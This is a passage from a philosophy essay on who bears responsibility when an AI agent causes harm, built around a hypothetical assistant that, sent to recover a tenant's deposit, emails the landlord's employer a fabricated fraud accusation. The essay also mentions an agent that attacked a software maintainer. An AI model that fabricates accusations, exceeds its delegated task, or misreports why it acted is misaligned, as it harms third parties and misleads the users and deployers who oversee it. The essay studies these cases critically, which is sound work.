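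This argument has an advantage over Himma's because a judge cannot measure shame but can ask whether a penalty changes an agent's conduct and who can undo the change. One objection, which draws on a point in Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), is that people punish corporations with fines even though a corporation is unlikely to respond with the right sort of feeling. But a fine affects a corporation's conduct because the people in it care about money and their jobs. The tenant's agent has no such people in it, so a fine for its conduct would reach the deployer's managers, and the deployer would pay it.

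Some of Schmitz and Bryson's reasons concern only government, such as their worry that using the same AI throughout an administration would reduce the variety of moral outlooks that keeps the administration stable. But their point about penalties applies equally to a private dispute over a deposit. They base that point on how digital systems work and did not test how any system responds to penalties.

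Their account of the purpose is also rather narrow. The landlord may want to deter future accusations, but he first wants to know why this one happened and wants someone to withdraw it. The argument shows that an AI is poorly suited to bearing consequences, but an AI that no penalty could deter might still help explain the accusation.

### Companies as a model

A company can pursue goals that differ from those of its members, and people already hold companies responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List suggests that people could come to treat some AI systems similarly. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody bore as much legal responsibility as seemed appropriate. Holding the company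 itself responsible could have filled this gap.

List argues that an entity must meet three conditions before anyone can properly hold it responsible. It must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information those judgments require. And it must control which option it chooses. A responsibility gap is not enough to make something responsible, so a hurricane that destroys a town is not to blame even if no human is at fault.

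The tenant's agent meets several of these conditions, at least in part. It had access to the relevant information, since it had the lease and the entire correspondence, which contained no sign of forged bills. It also had several options, including writing to the landlord again or asking the tenant what to do. It had control, at least in the sense that nothing external forced it to send the accusation. The main doubt is whether it was capable of moral judgment. List distinguishes an intentional agent, which pursues goals, from a moral agent, which can also assess them. His comparison with companies depends on an AI being "conversable", a term he takes from Philip Pettit. This means that people can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and receive a justification in return.

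A company may be conversable only because it has conversable people in it. If the landlord complained to a well-run firm, a compliance officer could understand the complaint and persuade a manager to act on it. An AI system has no such members. List acknowledges this difficulty and replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, so a machine might become conversable in another way. He does not claim that any truly conversable AI exists.

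His practical proposal is more cautious than his theory. He would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system, or at least its legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Assets or insurance might also have to be available to pay for harm. The tenant's agent owns nothing, so under this scheme the landlord would still need to find a representative with assets.

### Holding machines responsible in part

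Tigard suggests that the choice between full responsibility and none is too crude. One view is that a person must be responsible before others can properly hold her responsible. Another treats holding people responsible as the more basic practice, and draws on a 1962 lecture by P. F. Strawson about resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes. On that view, people can adapt parts of the practice to machines, and might, for example, use sanctions to change how a system behaves without supposing that it feels guilty.

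Tigard admits that these mechanisms fall short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions may work less well on an AI more intelligent than humans. In a later article, Tigard concedes that AI is too different in kind from humans to be a candidate for the same sort of moral responsibility. The mechanisms still have a limited use, since the deployer could correct the agent after the accusation and check that it did not do the same to another landlord. Calling this "holding the agent responsible" is harmless as long as nobody thinks it has settled the landlord's complaint.

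Behdadi and Munthe propose replacing the question of whether machines are moral agents with the question of how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning blame. They find that people in the debate over machine moral agency use different concepts of it and often talk past each other, and that settling the debate would give little practical guidance anyway. The answer to their new question could vary with the practice. It might make sense to ask the tenant's agent what it did and to correct it, but be pointless to demand compensation from it. The agent could draft a retraction, but the firm would want the tenant to vouch for it.

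This is a better way to organise the tenant's case, but the old question remains. Before including the agent in the practice of apology, people would have to decide what its apology was worth, which depends partly on what it can understand or feel. Behdadi and Munthe also identify what they call a demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who ought to count, while a looser one may include machines that should not.

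They argue that it is better to treat some non-agents as moral agents than to exclude a real one. That makes sense if the risk is of wronging the machine. But in a dispute about harm, wrongly treating the machine as a moral agent harms someone else. The landlord could no longer call a person to account, only a program that cannot repair anything.

### Testing the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026

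Fluent answers to ethical questions are weak evidence that an agent meets List's or Himma's conditions. A stricter test is to give the agent the same case several times, changing only details that should not matter, such as the landlord's name or the order of the facts. An agent that condemned the accusation in one version and approved it in another would not be applying a stable principle.

Consistent answers to moral questions would still not be enough, because the tenant only asked her agent to get her deposit back. In a task like hers, the agent has to notice for itself when a rule against false accusations becomes relevant. The appropriate test is therefore to give the agent the task, with the email account and an unhelpful landlord, and see whether it avoids the conduct it condemns in conversation. It might fail because, as Dignum and Dignum point out, it keeps no separate record of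 its goal to check its next step against.

An agent's explanations also need to be checked against other evidence. Suppose the landlord asked the agent why it had accused him, and it replied that several former tenants had complained. The model would produce this reply the same way it produced the accusation, by continuing a text, and that process does not guarantee that the reply gives the real cause. People also misreport their own motives, so an inaccurate explanation does not by itself show that the agent is not a moral agent.

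Investigators can get such evidence even though nobody fully understands the network. Schmitz and Bryson cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that a legitimate explanation must hold up when circumstances vary slightly, identify causes, and show what humans contributed. An investigator could rerun the tenant's task without the deployer's instruction to keep following up. She would need many runs because the model's choices are partly random. If the agent wrote to employers much less often without the instruction, then the instruction was one of the causes. This procedure can show what produced the accusation even if the agent is untruthful or has no reasons of its own.

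How long a sanction affects such an agent depends on which part of the system it changes. A rebuke from the tenant becomes part of the text that the model processes and may influence the next message, but the effect ends when that text is gone. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the rebuke can last longer, but anyone with access to the notes can delete it. Retraining changes the model's weights and can make similar accusations less likely, but it also affects every other product that adopts the retrained model, including assistants that have never accused anyone.

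It is therefore unclear what the punishment would apply to. The agent that wrote to the firm was a combination of the model, the deployer's instructions, the tenant's permissions and a particular message history. Deleting the assistant would break up that combination, but the model would keep running elsewhere.

Retraining resembles deterrence because it makes bad conduct less likely, as punishment is supposed to do. But the developer decides which conduct to discourage and can later reverse that decision. Even an agent that considered the prospect of retraining while it worked would depend on the developer to preserve that disposition. Schmitz and Bryson have this dependence in mind when they deny that such systems can take part in accountability as humans do.

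### Whether passing a test would release the user

Judged by what a user sees, current agents can pass Floridi and Sanders's test, and they are at least implicit ethical agents on Moor's scale. Neither result excuses the tenant, because both describe the agent as a source of harm without making it a target of blame, just as a guard dog can be the source of a bite while people blame whoever let it out.

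An AI agent that really met Johnson's or Himma's more demanding conditions might relieve its user of some of the blame. Suppose the tenant had given the same instruction to an adult debt collector, who then invented the fraud. Most people would blame him first, because he knew what he was doing and chose to do it. They would blame her only if she had chosen him carelessly or ignored warning signs about him. List makes a similar point about parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults.

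Even then, as after a debt collector's lie, she would have to retract the accusation, and someone would have to compensate the landlord.

Nobody has shown that current agents meet those conditions, so the tenant cannot transfer her share of the blame to her agent. But she does not necessarily inherit the blame that the agent cannot take. List argues that humans are responsible for what an AI does only to the extent that they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. The tenant authorised the agent to send email, and the companies designed and offered the agent. List warns that the blame for such contributions may add up to less than a person would deserve for sending the same email.

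## Tracing whose agency the AI exercises

The tenant cannot hand her share of the blame to the agent. A stronger claim is that the accusation itself belongs to her, because the agent was using power she had given it. The argument runs:

1. The agent's goal and permissions came from the tenant.
2. Whoever acts through another owns what the other does.
3. Therefore the tenant owns the accusation.

Owning an act, in this sense, means being open to praise or blame for it as if one had done it oneself, though the owner may still have an excuse.

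### What came from the tenant

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) borrows from economics the idea of a principal who delegates a task to an agent without specifying how to do it. The agent has different information and incentives from the principal. The paper treats humans as the principals and algorithmic systems as the agents. Its signs of agency resemble the AI Agent Index's criteria, but it treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it depends less on instructions about method or on a human step before it acts, and if it does more to pursue a set objective and plan ahead.

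The tenant added to her assistant's agency by giving it a goal without a method ("Please get it back for me") and by letting it send messages without her approval. The product could already pursue goals and plan for them.

This account gives a reason to doubt premise 1. Chan and colleagues compare a search engine, where a researcher types every query and picks every paper, with a system that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review. The second system has more agency because the researcher no longer chooses the papers. So the more agency a system has, the less of its conduct comes from its user's instructions. The tenant gave her agent the goal and access to her email, but neither the idea of writing to an employer nor the fraud came from her.

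Premise 1 is safer if it says that the agent's power came from several people, including the tenant. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares modern AI with artificial servants of legend such as Talos and the Golem, places moral responsibility "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". *Behind the Paper*, a philosopher's note on an article about human–AI "co-agency", argues that an AI's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design, so nobody can work out responsibility by looking only at the individual user. Chan and colleagues also deny that calling a system an agent moves any responsibility onto it, and they want to hold companies, regulators and developers accountable. With this change to Premise 1, however, the argument's conclusion also applies to several people, not just the tenant.

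### Lawyers and brokers

Premise 2 looks most plausible in professions whose members act for clients. *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers 2009) uses these professions as a model for computers. Philosophers usually picture a moral agent as someone who pursues her own interests within moral limits, whereas a surrogate agent pursues a client's interests. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* illustrates the parallel with share trading. An investor used to telephone a broker, who found a buyer and made the sale. Now she enters the order on a trading platform and software finds the buyer and makes the sale, so only the means have changed.

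Four features of the relationship between a client and a human surrogate carry over to the tenant's agent. A client authorizes a surrogate to handle a range of activities, as the tenant did for correspondence about her deposit. The role also limits what a surrogate may do. Some legal systems, for example, bar lawyers from taking on clients with conflicting interests. A surrogate must meet a standard of diligence, and a diligent one would have looked for evidence before alleging fraud. A surrogate also needs accurate information from the client. The tenant provided it, since the lease and the letters were in her inbox and a careful reader would have found no forged bills in them.

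The surrogate model fails when the surrogate does something wrong. Johnson and Powers point out that a client can sue a human surrogate who falls below the standard. People can also blame the surrogate, as they would the debt collector who invented a fraud, so the client is responsible for the decision to pursue the dispute but not for the lie. When the surrogate is software, no one is in the surrogate's position to take that blame, and the comparison with lawyers gives no reason to shift it to the client.

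Johnson and Powers suggest that people should develop standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation. Only the developer and the deployer could have built the tenant's assistant to meet such a standard. The tenant couldn't have, just as a client can't write the rules of the legal profession.

A computer agent can also overstep its authority to serve someone other than its user. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* gives the example of an agent that visits a website for its user and also collects training data for the company behind its model. The tenant's agent's overstepping is harder to recognise because the agent was serving her when it wrote to the firm.

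### The Volkswagen software

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, distinguish causal agency, which an alarm clock has when it wakes someone, from intentional agency, which starts from a person's intentions. They use the term "triadic agency" for the combination of the two when people act with technology. A user delegates a goal to a designer, who creates an artefact with the causal agency to achieve it. All three contribute to the result, but only the user and designer can be responsible for it, because only they have intentions.

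Their example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned on exhaust-cleaning equipment during a test and turned it off in normal driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. In this triad, top management was the user, the engineers were the designers, and the software was the artefact. Management claimed that the engineers had acted alone after realising that the engines would never pass without expensive improvements. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that management had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to report failure.

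This does not clearly support the thesis, even though the user set the goal and remains answerable for how others reached it. Johnson and Verdicchio use "user" for whoever commissions the artefact, and they note that the end user may be someone else. Volkswagen's end users were the drivers, and it would be absurd to blame them for the fraud. The tenant did not commission the assistant, just as the drivers did not commission the software. In the triad that produced the assistant, the deployer resembles Volkswagen's management, and its instruction to keep following up resembles the pressure on the engineers.

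She did commission a task, however, so a variant of the case is closer to hers. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI comes up with the same trick. Management is now the only party in the triad with intentions, but Johnson and Verdicchio do not conclude that it is completely responsible. They go back to the earlier triad that created the AI and ask what management and the human software engineers thought about illegal solutions. Management may have asked for a system that solves problems whether or not the solution is legal, or the engineers may have neglected to ask whether the system would have to obey the law.

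The tenant's request has the same structure. She set the goal, the agent designed a solution, and the email was the artefact. But she had no part in an earlier step, in which people at the two companies shaped what the assistant would do when polite reminders failed.

Johnson and Verdicchio's reason for holding only humans responsible supports the same conclusion. Like Schmitz and Bryson, they regard responsibility as a means of motivating people, so it belongs with those who can make bad outcomes less likely. The tenant could have made them less likely for one landlord by approving her messages before they were sent, while the companies could have done so for everyone their customers write to.

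### The start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, ties responsibility more closely to the person who sets a machine going. In his thought experiment, a car factory runs by itself once someone has pressed a button. In a normal cycle, the robots build the car as designed, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for it. In another cycle, a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible if this car hurts someone. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because their program made them adaptable from the beginning.

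He then considers the principal-agent view of Chan and colleagues, on which an AI has agency because a human delegated a task to it. His objection has three steps:

1. Delegating a task to a person transfers responsibility for carrying it out, provided that the person accepts the task.
2. A program can neither accept nor refuse a task. Once someone starts it, it runs.
3. Starting a program is therefore only activation, and no responsibility passes to the program.

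Calderonio compares this with forcing a person to do a job, which does not make the job that person's responsibility either. He applies the argument to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. The commander chose to activate it and could foresee that it might make errors, so people can blame the commander. How much a user must foresee is a separate question, but whatever the answer, the weapon would not have killed anyone if the commander had not activated it.

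The argument gives a good reason why the tenant cannot say that the deposit became the assistant's responsibility once she had handed it over. It gives less reason to think that the accusation is hers, partly because today's assistants do decline some requests. Calderonio anticipates this objection, replying that a built-in refusal expresses the will of the programmer who set the criteria for it. But then a failure to refuse must also be traceable to the programmer. If the developer could have trained its model not to accuse people without evidence, this reasoning attributes the accusation to the developer rather than the user.

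Starting something does not by itself make a person responsible for what results. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, gives the example of someone who starts a cricket match. If the ball knocks a fielder unconscious, that person is not responsible for the injury merely because they started the match.

An AI agent also has many possible triggers, including other people and other agents. If the landlord had answered the second reminder, his answer would have set the agent working again, but nobody would say that he owned its next email. Shapira and colleagues observed agents that triggered one another, and they list the "triggering user" separately from the owner among those who might be responsible. The tenant differs from the landlord because she gave the agent its goal and access to her account. The case for attributing the agent's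 emails to her therefore rests on those contributions, and the fact that she triggered it adds little.

### Partners and instruments

Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that philosophers worry too much about responsibility gaps because they picture robots acting alone. A self-driving car pursues a goal and follows traffic rules, but people chose that goal and can stop the car or change its software. Nyholm compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two are collaborating and the parent is in charge. Similarly, if an adult and a child with a gun rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even though the child does most of the work.

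The tenant initiated the task, as the adult did, but she did not supervise it. Not supervising the child would not excuse the bank robber, because he wanted a robbery. The tenant is more like an adult who sends a child into the bank to withdraw money and later learns that the child has robbed it. People would ask why he sent a child alone and who gave the child a gun.

Nyholm contrasts two crashes from 2016. After one of its test cars hit a bus, Google said that it bore some of the responsibility. After a fatal crash in a car on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". In a privately owned car whose maker keeps updating it, the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means. Nyholm does not say who is then most responsible, but he proposes questions for finding out, which also apply to the deposit dispute:

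- Who supervises the system? Nobody was supervising the agent, because the tenant had chosen not to.
- Who can stop it? The tenant could disconnect her email, and the deployer could shut the service down.
- Whose preferences does its manner of working follow? The tenant expressed none, so it followed those of the deployer and the developer.
- Who is best placed to observe it? The deployer probably was, since it held the log, although the tenant could have looked in her folder of sent mail.
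- Who understands how it works? The developer does, at least roughly.

de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that the answers can point to different people, as they do here. When one person sets the goal and another determines the means, each of them collaborates with the machine, but they do not collaborate with each other. It is then unclear how much each should answer for, even after everyone involved has come to light.

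Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, doubts that people and machines collaborate. When two people take a walk together, both intend to walk together. A passenger in a car intends to use it to get home, and the car can do its job without any intention about the two of them. Köhler therefore treats an AI as an instrument and compares it to a working dog, which also has some agency. Whoever trains and sells an attack dog must prepare it properly, make sure the user can control it, and explain the risks. Whoever uses it must protect bystanders and must not take it where the danger is too great. Köhler thinks the standards for AI should be stricter, because people have more control over a machine than over a dog. If everyone has met these duties and something still goes wrong, it was an accident and nobody is to blame.

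Köhler's account does not need premise 2. The tenant answers for how she used the assistant and the companies for how they prepared it, and neither has to treat the accusation as their own act. This fits the case better than collaboration does, since the assistant and the tenant never shared a plan. It also means that bad training and careless use do not excuse each other.

### Acting for one user or for thousands

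Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that we often do not know whom an artificial agent acts for, although all of the above assumes that we do. She calls an artificial agent a moral proxy when it decides on behalf of a human. It might be a proxy for the individual user, or for the designers, distributors and regulators who can control how many such agents behave. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* shows how easily the two are confused. It describes the agent as a proxy for its designer's intent, but leaves the end user with the final responsibility for using it.

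Thoma uses an example to show that the choice between them matters. An automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At Accident 1, the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at Accident 1 and 1.5 at Accident 2. Thoma nevertheless believes that many people would choose Accident 1 after careful thought, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds it even harder to fault them if the chance of saving three people is only 34%, although the expected number at Accident 2 is still slightly higher, at 1.02.

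Now suppose a designer must settle one hundred such choices at once. The cases are independent, and the system must choose the same way in all of them.

| | One rescue | One hundred rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Always Accident 1 | 1 person saved for certain | 100 people saved for certain |
| Always Accident 2 | 50% chance of saving 3, otherwise none | 150 people saved on average |

The risky policy saves fewer than 100 people only if 33 or fewer of the hundred rescues succeed, since 34 successes already save 102. Thoma puts the chance of this below 0.5%, and it is about 0.04%. By choosing the safe policy, the designer would give up about fifty lives to avoid that small risk. The argument depends on the numbers, though. With the 34% chance, the risky policy would do worse than the safe one in nearly half of all sets of a hundred, and the designer would need tens of thousands of cases before the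 risky policy was almost certain to save more people.

Someone who faces the choice once may therefore reasonably prefer the safe option, while someone who makes it for thousands of systems should prefer the risky one. Engineers usually build artificial agents to maximise the expected value of some score. Thoma points out that this implicitly takes the designer's side.

She thinks this challenges the popular view that users and designers share responsibility for what an AI does. People who will have to answer for a decision have some claim that it should be reasonable from their point of view. The rescue centre's system can follow only one policy, so either the user or the designer will have a complaint. If it follows the designer's policy, it will sometimes save nobody when it could have saved one person for certain, and it seems unfair to hold a local user responsible for a gamble they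 would have rejected. If it follows the user's more cautious policy, more people will almost certainly die overall, and it seems unfair to hold the designer responsible for the higher death toll.

The deployer's instruction to keep following up is a policy of this kind. Over thousands of disputes, it may recover more money than giving up early, even if it occasionally makes a dispute worse. A tenant with a single landlord, from whom she may need a reference, might prefer to send two polite reminders and then stop. If she had no say in how persistent the agent was, it is unfair to treat its persistence as her choice. Thoma discusses settings that let users adjust such things, which would strengthen the case for holding them responsible. The tenant's only setting controlled whether she saw the messages and did not affect how persistent the agent was.

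Two things limit how far Thoma's argument applies here. First, a false accusation is not a reasonable gamble from anyone's point of view, so neither the tenant nor the deployer can complain that the other's perspective required it. Second, Thoma sets aside the question of who bears the risk. In her example, a rescue centre weighs lives against lives, whereas the AI's persistence benefits tenants at the risk of harming landlords. A deployer that counted only recovered deposits would leave out that harm, which would be a mistake even by a designer's standards.

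Despite the conflict, the deployer could still answer for the policy and the user for deciding to use a product that follows it. Thoma grants that users usually make that final decision and may know how the system will act in hard cases. But the tenant did not know about the instruction, so it is uncertain whether the tenant bears even this smaller share of responsibility.

### Employees and grown children

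The most general objection to the argument is that the source of a power does not settle who is responsible for its use. An employee gets his goals, his authority and his computer from his employer, but if he spreads a lie about a competitor to win a contract, people blame him. Chan and colleagues mention that employers can be liable for negligent hiring, but careless hiring is the employer's own wrong, which is different from being responsible for the lie. List makes a similar point about parents and their grown children.

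A defender of the thesis can reply that in both comparisons a responsible adult has taken over. Calderonio makes this reply about children, arguing that parents lose control as a child learns to decide for itself, whereas an AI never leaves human care because somebody must always start it and give it input. The reply is partly right, since it makes more sense to look back to the source when there is no responsible adult in between. But an AI depends on its developer and deployer at least as much as on its user, so the reply does not show that we should look back to the tenant in particular.

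Porter offers the best repair of premise 2 by basing ownership on delegation instead of origin. In delegation, the principal initiates the task, the proxy takes her place in carrying it out, and she authorises it to do so. The person who started the cricket match did only the first of these. Porter holds that when all three are present, the results are as attributable to the principal as if she had acted personally, even if she did not foresee them.

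Porter adds two qualifications that make the principle much less harsh. First, a principal can be open to moral appraisal for a harm without being to blame for it. Blame depends on whether she was negligent or exposed others to a risk that her purpose did not justify. Second, an autonomous system has more than one kind of principal. In Porter's example, a self-driving car injures a child while its owner, Jacinta, is on her way to the supermarket. Jacinta is the reason the car was on the road, but its behavior there came from those who designed and approved it. Porter concludes that the system stands in for the user in its operation and, within limits set by regulators, for the developer in its reasoning.

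The weak point is authorisation. Porter thinks that a user tacitly authorises the agent just by knowingly handing over a task, and that anyone who delegates takes on the consequences. This is convincing for mistakes within the task. The tenant could hardly have disowned a reminder that the agent sent to the wrong address, for example. But sending an employer an accusation of fraud is a different task. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that the person who grants an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. Here, the tenant could let the agent use her own email account, but she had no right to let it put the landlord's reputation at risk.

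### The end, the means and the dispositions

The derivation argument works better for some parts of the agent's conduct than for others. The goal of recovering the deposit came from the tenant alone, so she is responsible for it and for whatever pursuing it in an ordinary way would cause, such as the landlord's irritation at two reminders. If she had told the agent to get him fired, the argument would support the thesis almost completely, and it would hardly matter that the agent had picked the method. But she had every right to ask for the deposit back, so her responsibility for that goal is no reason to blame her.

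The means were partly the tenant's. The reminders were the obvious way to do what she had asked. The agent chose to search for the employer and make the accusation, and both choices are what *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls delegation failures, in which an agent departs from the conduct its user expected. The tenant is responsible for her decisions to let the agent send email from her account and to leave no one in a position to stop it. The email's content would be more attributable to her if she had read a draft and let it go out, or if she had kept using the agent after it did the same thing in an earlier dispute.

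The agent tended to make up a claim when it had no evidence and to apply more pressure when it got no reply. These dispositions probably came from the developer's training and the deployer's standing instruction, and the tenant had no part in either. The argument therefore gives the thesis almost no support here, and the same reasoning would make the companies the owners.

The companies could raise the same objection as the tenant. Nobody at the developer trained the model to accuse landlords of fraud, just as the tenant never asked it to, and a general tendency in the model is only distantly connected to a particular email. Blaming the companies would require identifying something they did or failed to do, such as releasing the assistant without testing how it behaves when the other side stops replying.

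Nobody has established who added the line "Don't stand down" to the personality file of the agent that attacked the software maintainer, so even the source of its disposition is uncertain. If the operator wrote the line, the agent's stubbornness came from the operator after all. If the agent wrote it, the operator's contribution was permission to rewrite the file.

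## Judging what the user controlled and could foresee

The tenant did not choose the accusation, but she may still be to blame for letting it happen. Blame traditionally requires control and knowledge, and she and the two companies each met those conditions only in part. Some philosophers conclude that machines like her agent can do serious harm for which nobody deserves blame.

### How a responsibility gap opens

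Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies in a manual what a device will do, so the operator can predict its behavior and accepts responsibility by using it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode.

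Matthias then reduces the operator's control in steps. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In the next case, the vehicle steers itself and learns by storing a picture of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross. It also falls into a hole, but no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars.

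The designers of a system that learns by trial and error must allow it to make some errors, so such mistakes are not always defects. In another of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's performance will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that the usual ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

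The tenant's agent did not learn in this way, since the model's weights stayed the same while it worked. Her difficulty is closer to the one with the candle. Nobody could write a manual listing everything an assistant might do with an email account and a web search, and a general warning that it may act in unintended ways does little to help her predict what it will do. But Matthias allows for more blame than his conclusion suggests. He concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising the dangers. People fully controlled that decision, which they made before the lift began to learn.

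Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And if it really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
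- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that shells may go astray. But if the aircraft chooses its own targets, his orders do not determine whom it kills.
- The machine is a suitable target of blame only if people could punish it, and for that it would have to be capable of suffering that others found morally compelling.

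Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to be blamed themselves. He thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Using the weapons would therefore be unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the commanding officer, if he answers for something he could not control.

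This argument does less to excuse the tenant than it seems to. Sparrow thinks the officer escapes responsibility only if the machine chooses in some fuller sense than being unpredictable, and he accepts the comparison with artillery for the weapons that existed when he wrote. The tenant's agent had little or no autonomy of that kind, so her position resembles the artillery officer's. However, it is less clear that she knew what harm a stray email could do than that the officer knows the danger of a stray shell.

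### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that writers on the subject have run several problems together. They distinguish four:

- In a culpability gap, people have acted wrongly but each has a legitimate excuse, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or avoided the outcome. Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with this one.
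- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to one another why something happened. A doctor who uses an opaque diagnostic system, for example, may be unable to give her patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get such an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works.
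- In an active responsibility gap, people are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

The tenant's case opens a moral accountability gap. When the firm asks why she accused its employee, she cannot give any reason, good or bad. The deployer could largely close this gap by giving her the log. There is no public accountability gap because no public body is involved, though there might have been one if a city housing office had used the same assistant to collect unpaid rent.

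There was probably an active responsibility gap before the agent sent anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that limiting its harms is not her job. A manager at the deployer who looked only at the number of recovered deposits would be in the same position. The tenant surely knew that she should not harm her landlord, but she may not have realised that she needed to supervise the assistant.

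Whether there is also a culpability gap is disputed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a 2025 Cambridge handbook, warns against confusing such a gap with not knowing who is to blame. Someone who steps in chewing gum may never find out who dropped it, but whoever did is to blame. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The landlord should therefore check the log before he concludes that nobody is at fault.

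### Blaming the decision to delegate

The most direct reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that a person can be responsible for an event she could not control once it began. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he knew the risk, could weigh it against his wish to drive, and chose to get into the car. The chapter treats the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car in the same way. They cannot know when or where an accident will happen, but they know, or at least ought to know, what kinds are possible.

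The example is persuasive, but knowledge of a risk cannot be all that matters. The same chapter describes a careful scientist who drops a tube of poison when a fly gets in her eye, and it holds her only causally responsible for the deaths that follow. Yet she also knew that people sometimes drop things, and she chose to handle the tube. The best explanation of the difference is that her risk was reasonable and the driver's was not. To judge the tenant, we therefore need to ask how likely the harm was, how serious it could be, and how easily she could have guarded against it. She could have done so by reading just three emails, which counts against her.

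The answer also depends on how precisely she had to foresee the harm. Language models are commonly known to make things up, so she could foresee that an assistant might send something false in her name, but not that it would find the landlord's employer and accuse the landlord of forging repair bills. For blame, it seems enough that she could foresee the general kind of harm, as the driver could foresee a collision without foreseeing this cyclist. But the kind of harm must be more specific than "something might go wrong", which is true of every tool.

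Even if the tenant was careless to let the assistant send messages without approval, thousands of other customers may have done the same, and nearly all of them caused no harm. She was no more careless than they were. If people blame her more than them, they are blaming her partly for bad luck, which philosophers call moral luck. If they blame her only for the carelessness, the blame is small compared with what happened to the landlord, and some of the gap remains.

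Tigard instead argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not created such a gap. He opposes both the pessimists, who would restrict AI because of the gap, and the optimists, who hope to bridge it, because both assume it exists. He sees responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. This view gives the landlord much of what he needs, since he can demand an explanation, ask for a correction and insist on changes to the product without first proving that anyone was culpable. But it does not make anyone culpable if no one was, and it helps most with the accountability gaps, where a practice of asking and answering can supply what was missing.

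### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs (2022) places the burden of proof on pessimists to show when responsibility gaps occur and why anyone should worry about them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* addresses the second point by examining the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent a repetition, which a programmer may achieve by repairing the system, without anyone being punished. Another is to affirm the victim's dignity, which people can also do in other ways. A soldier's funeral, for example, can express the value of his life.

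A public retraction could likewise restore much of the landlord's standing, whether or not anyone deserved punishment. But someone has to issue the retraction, and someone has to pay for the repair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can count on an excuse have less incentive to prevent harm, that victims are then less likely to receive compensation, and that frustrated victims may look for a scapegoat. A programmer can fix the agent without being to blame, but a deployer that nobody holds to account may not ask her to.

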